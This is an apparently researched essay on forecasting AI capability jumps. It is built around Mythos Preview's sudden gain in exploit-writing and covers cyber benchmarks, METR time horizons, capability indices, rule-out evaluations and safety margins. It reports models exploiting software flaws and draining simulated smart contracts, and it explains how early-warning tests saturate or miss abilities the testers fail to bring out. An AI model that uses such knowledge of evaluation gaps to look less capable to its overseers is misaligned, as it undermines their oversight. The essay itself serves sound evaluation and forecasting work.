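Skill at finding flaws was a natural precursor, because an attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it. By late 2025 an earlier model, Opus 4.5, could already do nearly everything in CyberGym, but that result didn't show how soon models would be able to exploit the flaws they found. In a March post, Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that the gap between finding and exploiting was unlikely to last very long. They were right, but they gave no date or probability. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24, ten days before the post appeared, so the remark may have partly reflected knowledge of the new model.

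The two successful exploits were a better clue. As with repeated sampling, even a rare success shows that an ability is within reach. But two are too few to extrapolate from. If there were 300 attempts, the true success rate could have been anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.4%.

If an exploit takes ten equally reliable steps, two successes in 300 attempts imply that each step worked about 61% of the time, and a 72% success rate implies about 97%. The failure rate at each step would have fallen from 39% to 3%, which is a large improvement, so the all-or-nothing metric explains only part of the jump. A forecaster who expected the next model to reach 80% per step would have predicted an overall success rate of only 11%.

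Anthropic also has a test that gives partial credit. It regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause, from level 1 (a basic crash) to level 5 (complete control). Opus 4.6 reached level 1 in roughly 150 to 175 cases, level 2 in about 100 and level 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, roughly double the Opus 4.6 count, along with a handful at levels 3 and 4 and ten at level 5. Someone who had seen only the Opus 4.6 results would probably have concluded that level 5 was still far off.

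ExploitBench might have given a clearer warning. It splits exploitation into 16 abilities in five levels. All the models Cheng and colleagues describe could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress at the next stage. That result would have shown, two months before the Mythos announcement, that models had begun to get past triggering flaws. But the benchmark came out only after the announcement, and Cheng and colleagues say that no public exploit benchmark available in April was hard enough for Mythos Preview. We also don't know how often models reach a middle level on such a test and then stay there, so this precursor's false-alarm rate is unknown.

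A test can also accidentally hide an ability. Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, scored higher on the Firefox test after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable flaws. Anthropic's researchers guessed from a few transcripts that Sonnet 4.6 had been wasting its attempts on those two flaws, which it could recognize as promising but could not exploit.

Early signs during training also suggested that Mythos Preview would have very strong general abilities, and Anthropic held its first 24-hour safety review before letting staff use the model widely. But these signs were about general ability. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained the model to write exploits, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Someone checking for training aimed at exploitation would therefore have found none.

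The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a trend that showed cyber capability rising, but it underestimated the increase. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of security tasks that models complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the expected growth over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can't tell by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt.

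AISI first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. A later checkpoint did much better and became the first model to solve a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that an early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in security skills, while the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. People who tested the early checkpoint could see that the model was very capable, but they would have underestimated the final version.

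### How large was the jump?

The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index that mostly measures exploitation. Scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so a jump is fairly certain, though its size is unclear. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

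Many of the older benchmarks were saturated, meaning the best models already scored close to the maximum. Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic gave it from the Cybench benchmark on all ten tries. Saturated tests can make a much better model look only slightly better, which is one reason some people thought Mythos Preview was no stronger than GPT-5.5. ExploitBench and ExploitGym revealed a large gap between the two models. But a forecaster in February didn't have those tests, so even a perfect extrapolation of the available scores could have missed much of the jump.

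On one test the jump was much less striking. Anthropic measures how much money its models can steal, in simulation, by exploiting financial programs called smart contracts. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best Claude model. Since Opus 4.5 the amount stolen had been doubling every 0.7 months, so the gain is less than three weeks' progress at that rate. This probably understates the improvement, because Mythos Preview exploited every contract in the test and had little room to score higher. Anthropic had earlier said it expected the doubling to level off eventually, but so far it hasn't.

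The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is weaker than the evidence for a jump in exploiting them. Among 21 organizations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, which may explain much of the rise. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advance in finding them is uncertain.

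### Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic also tracks general ability. Its index, the AECI, is a version of one that Epoch AI publishes, and it combines hundreds of benchmarks. The method comes from school testing, where examiners estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In its usual form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model with C equal to D scores 50%. If a is 0.3, a model with C 10 points above D scores 95%, and one 20 points above scores 99.8%. The second 10 points add less than 5 percentage points, a difference that a few badly written questions could hide. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its index score was quite uncertain.

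To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the models before a chosen date, the breakpoint, and another to the models after it:

slope ratio = slope after the breakpoint / slope before it

A ratio of 2 means that progress has doubled in speed. The ratio for Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so an error of 2 points in the Mythos score changes the later slope by about 12 points a year, nearly as much as the entire earlier slope. The 4.3 is therefore much less reliable than the 1.86.

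Anthropic also recalculated the index for each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. This is a sensible test for false alarms, and few of the earthquake precursors were tested this way. Still, the slope ratio can detect a jump only after the new model exists.

### One step or a steeper trend

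The next forecast depends on whether Mythos Preview was a single step up or the start of faster progress. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line, but Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above it. At the old slope of 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. If Mythos Preview was a single step, models of its kind should stay about five months ahead of the old trend. If the slope also doubled, they would be about 17 months ahead after a year.

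The Opus 4.7 result seems to favor a single step, which may have occurred because Mythos Preview belongs to a new and apparently larger family of models. But Anthropic must have built most of Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could have helped much with the work, so the result is weak evidence about the longer trend. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at security tasks. On one benchmark of complete attacks, it scored 36.7%, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8.

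The two explanations can both be true. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

The most detailed study of the question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index behind this estimate had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

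When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason, according to METR, is that Anthropic's own figures understated its earlier models' performance, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do, in which case the higher figure could be about right.

METR's evidence included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos Preview with no change in slope. The unreleased models rule that out, but not a step combined with a smaller acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. That seems at least as plausible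 as a plain doubling of the slope. It would also mean that forecasters faced both an unexpected jump and a faster trend, and that outsiders had too little data to separate the two.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. A forecast based on compute alone would therefore have missed it. This evidence concerns general ability and doesn't show whether exploitation in particular will keep improving as fast.

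### Early-warning tests and margins

Developers' safety policies rely on a kind of precursor. If a dangerous ability requires certain simpler skills, a model that lacks those skills can't have the ability. Anthropic used to call such tests "rule-out" evaluations. A model that fails one is safe in that respect, and a model that passes needs closer study. The distance between passing the test and having the dangerous ability is the safety margin. It has to cover all the progress that could happen before the next test:

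margin > fastest plausible progress × time between tests

On Anthropic's index, for example, a developer that tests every three months needs a margin of 3.4 points at the old slope of 13.6 points a year. A cautious developer might double that to 6.8. But the index rose by about 8 points in the two months from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so even the doubled margin would have been too small.

The margin also has to cover capabilities that testers fail to bring out of a model. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up a piece of code. Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with the standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools) and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours, so changing the scaffold moved the same model from just below the eight-hour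 mark to well above the 40-hour mark. Mythos Preview made the code 399 times faster without the experimental scaffold.

Early-warning tests stop working once every new model passes them. Anthropic had used a set of research tasks to rule out the possibility that a model could dramatically speed up AI research. Mythos Preview and the models just before it beat the top human thresholds on all of these tasks, and Anthropic acknowledged that the tests no longer gave any evidence of safety.

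Anthropic then had to rely on softer evidence, mainly its own experience of using the model, along with a survey of 18 staff. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for automated research, roughly two years of progress in one year, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. METR (2026) criticized similar evidence in May, when it wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same threshold, partly because of the small sample and the framing of its staff survey.

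In another survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic argued that overall progress had sped up much less, because research also needs compute, and that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as large a gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) published a very different guess, that the pace would double once researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

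speed-up in progress = (gain in productivity)ᵉ

If a 40-fold gain doubles the pace, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only 30%. If a 3.5-fold gain doubles the pace, e is about 0.55, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by 115%. Anthropic is far below the threshold under the first estimate and just above it under the second, though the two estimates may not define productivity in quite the same way.

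Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview after seeing what the finished model could do, not because of any of these thresholds. The company states that its safety policy did not require the restriction.

### A threshold met in advance

By July 2026, Anthropic's policy let it act earlier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold applies if Anthropic observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

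In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

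At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might soon meet the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had met the threshold.

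Acting on a forecast makes sense here because the measurements are too imprecise to show quickly whether the pace of progress has doubled. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so a company that waited for the whole interval to rise above 2 could wait a long time. If the pace had doubled, six months of waiting would bring as much progress as a year did before. If the forecast were wrong, the main consequence would be that Anthropic had added safeguards it didn't need yet.

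But outsiders can't judge how good the forecast is, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

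## The record of published capability forecasts

Outsiders can't check forecasts that rest on redacted evidence, but they can check the many published forecasts that give dates and numbers. These cover AI's general level of ability, scores on individual benchmarks, and the dates when specific dangerous abilities will appear. Benchmark forecasts made a year ahead have sometimes been close. Forecasts of general ability have mostly underestimated the speed of progress, and the few forecasts of dangerous abilities have been the least accurate.

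### Scores on a single benchmark

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks over the next four years. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, which consists of high-school competition problems. For June 2022 the forecasters expected 57.1% on MMLU and 12.7% on MATH. The best scores by then were 67.5% and 50.3%, about 10 and 38 points higher. They had expected MATH scores to reach 52% in June 2025, but by June 2023 the record was already about 70%.

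The MATH forecast missed because of a single model, Google's Minerva, released at the end of June 2022. A month earlier, the best published score was 6.9%, so the forecast would have looked too high. The size of a forecast's error depends heavily on its deadline when one release can raise the record by more than 40 points.

Forecasts for 2025 went better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of the year. In February 2025 Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast three of the same scores for January 2026 from trends alone. They used a straight line to predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers, from its release date. An S-curve then converted the rating into a benchmark score. The results were:

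| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the time | Trend forecast | Median human forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 55% (72% with o3) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Security competition tasks | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | None | 60% | 72.6% |
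| FrontierMath | Very hard math problems | 2% (24% with o3) | None | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is the level of human experts. OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, in December 2024, while people were still answering the survey.

On SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench, the trend was slightly closer to the actual scores than the survey respondents were, so the survey gives no evidence that people forecast these benchmarks better than extrapolation does. On RE-Bench, the respondents were almost exactly right and the trend was far too low. But Pimpale and colleagues had only RE-Bench scores from tests in which little was done to bring out the models' full ability, and they warned that their forecast might be too conservative.

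The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. According to Epoch AI, before o3 the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score, and afterwards it was about 10% above, so the two errors largely canceled out.

People's forecast ranges for the benchmarks were also fairly well calibrated. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of their 80% ranges contained the true score. Ranges from trend extrapolation were sometimes too wide to be useful for planning. Pimpale and colleagues expected RE-Bench scores to reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. Their best guess for a score of 90% on Cybench was also December 2026. That range began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which had solved every Cybench challenge the company gave it.

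Some forecasts overestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, projected a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the end of that August. The actual score was about 75%, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025).

### METR's time horizon

Individual benchmarks soon become too easy, so forecasters of general ability need a measure with more room at the top. The most popular is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that can be written as:

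chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs to complete the task, H is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In METR's original test, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. This implies a β of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

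The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone, and it averages over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Growth at the earlier rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, while growth at the later rate multiplies it by ten. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the seven-month trend compares with METR's measurements as follows:

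| Date | Model | Seven-month trend | Measured horizon | Measured / trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.6 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.2 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.4 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0 hours | About 12 hours | 4.0 |
| November 2026 | Best public models | 7.2 hours | Up to 27 hours | 3.7 |

GPT-5's horizon is longer here than in the original test because METR later changed its tasks. On the seven-month trend, models would have reached 27 hours in December 2027, about 13 months later than they did. The November 2026 figure comes from a new set of harder tasks, so the last row is only a rough comparison.

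A forecaster who extrapolated from only the latest models could have done much better. METR had noted in March 2025 that growth might have sped up in 2024, and a four-month doubling time would have given a forecast of 32 hours for November 2026. But only a few models supported the faster trend, and it is easier to choose in hindsight.

The same choice came up again in January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with more tasks. The doubling time was 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Applied to Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours, these rates imply about 19, 37 and 90 hours a year later. METR then measured 27 hours, which is between the two slower forecasts. The 89-day trend was too fast, unless the new tasks give much shorter horizons than the old ones would have.

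*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes making this choice. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in March Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. With a month of 2026 left, the best published figure for public models is 27 hours, so the original forecast looks better than the revised one. A surprising model seems to have led to an overcorrection, as with FrontierMath after o3.

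The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were that long, and METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take at least eight hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks were unreliable.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is less sensitive to errors in the human completion times than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for such errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short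 and could make the growth rate wrong too.

A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that difficulty rises steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the speed-up as horizons rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about an hour in early 2025, but it can't explain the fast growth since then.

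It is also unclear how well the horizon measures general ability, since most of METR's tasks come from software, machine learning and security and have answers a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included work that requires more judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

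Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examines data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Naam calculates that 80% horizons inferred from a general capability index are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do any 27-hour job. It doesn't show that the benchmark forecast predicted progress that was too fast, because METR didn't measure messy office work. METR's cleaner tasks may be more relevant to security risks, since a program can often check whether an exploit works.

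### The date of a dangerous ability

Forecasts of dangerous abilities are rarer. For its 2024 paper on evaluating such abilities, Google DeepMind asked professional forecasters to predict future models' scores on its own tests in areas such as cyberattacks. These forecasts can be checked against the models' actual scores, but they don't establish what score would make a model dangerous.

The largest known forecasting miss comes from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked biology experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) about AI and biological weapons. Most participants expected that no model would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done so by the time the study came out. The experts' median estimate of the yearly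 chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached this milestone.

A model can pass a written test without being able to help someone make a virus, so the forecast may be less wrong about the danger itself than about the test. But a government that had planned around the forecast would have expected at least five more years before models passed this test.

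The 2025 survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, both from low to medium, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high. Epoch AI counts all three increases as having happened. Answering 50% to each question would have earned a slightly better Brier score than the median forecasts did. Three questions are very few, and OpenAI assigns the levels itself, so the forecasters had to predict the company's judgment as well as its models' capabilities.

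Forecasters were wrong about weapons mainly because they doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with little training. Forecasts for Cybench, the benchmark in the survey most closely tied to a dangerous ability, also had one of the largest errors. Some forecasters had expected developers to withhold high scores on a security test for fear of scrutiny. Others thought the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate from existing scores.

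Erdil (2025) offers a more general explanation in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. Extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and badly for those it can't do at all. Erdil's example is a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which omitted question answering, programming and mathematics. Someone who extrapolated from that table would have missed the abilities that mattered most by 2025.

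For abilities that AI lacks entirely, Erdil suggests reasoning from the resources that a human brain needs. He roughly calculates that this gives at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. This method can show that an ability is physically possible within some amount of compute, but not whether a model will learn to write exploits this spring or in three years.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

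In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared recent forecasts with what had happened since early 2025. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

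Some of the forecasts in the review were:

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open math problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
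| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The researchers surveyed in December 2024 were about 28 years too slow in their mathematics forecast. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% for 2030, and a score close to that arrived more than three years early. These misses are striking because Todd was more optimistic about progress than most.

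Todd's other formal forecasts went better. Todd predicted a six-hour 80% horizon by the end of 2026, twice what most people expected, and this seemed on track in October. The revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the leading developers at the end of 2026, is the only one that may prove too fast. Todd counts three formal forecasts inside the stated ranges and two outside, both much too slow.

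Todd gives two main reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. On an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% takes far more progress than going from 10% to 12%. It takes about as much as going from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of success.

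*AI 2027* did well by comparison. It described the course of events that its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Overall, AI has moved 70% to 90% as quickly as it described. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It overestimated progress on METR's 80% time horizon, which it projected would reach four hours at the end of 2025. Models did not reach three hours until April 2026.

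ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes another fast possibility that didn't happen. There had been reasonable arguments that models would reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 fell well short, but Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later.

These misses are not all independent. If progress speeds up for one reason, such as better reinforcement learning, forecasts of math, programming and revenue will all underestimate it. Todd's review covers one period of unusually fast progress. It is strong evidence that people underestimated progress in that period, but weaker evidence that they always will.

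### Which forecasts get marked and remembered

Reviewing forecasts before their deadline also overstates the share that were too slow. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too slow if models had passed the predicted score, but it couldn't prove too fast until December 31. This bias can't explain how 32% became 94%, but it applies to most of the table above and to Cotra's review, which came ten months before the deadline.

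The choice of benchmarks creates another bias. Researchers design new benchmarks to be hard for current models, and forecasters are most interested in those where scores are still low. Low scores have little room to fall, and a benchmark near the bottom of its S-curve may be about to reach the steep part. If it is, forecasters who add a few points a year will predict scores that are much too low. Benchmarks where scores stay low for years attract less attention, so the slow progress on them seldom appears in reviews like these.

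People also tend to remember whole scenarios for the parts that came true. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the rough size of the largest training run in 2024. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the scenario's political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. For instance, the internet did not split into separate ideological networks, and AI propaganda grew less than Kokotajlo had feared. To judge how much of the scenario's success was luck, we would also need to know how many other people wrote scenarios in 2021.

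An earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids part of the problem, because it covered many questions and the forecasters didn't choose them afterwards. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that the forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The 2025 survey showed a different pattern outside the benchmarks. Its median forecast for the combined revenue of three AI companies was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and respondents overestimated how much the American public would worry about technology.

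Who takes part also matters. The 421 people in that survey came mainly through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, but they forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. LEAP, the forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025, puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public, which makes the groups easier to compare.
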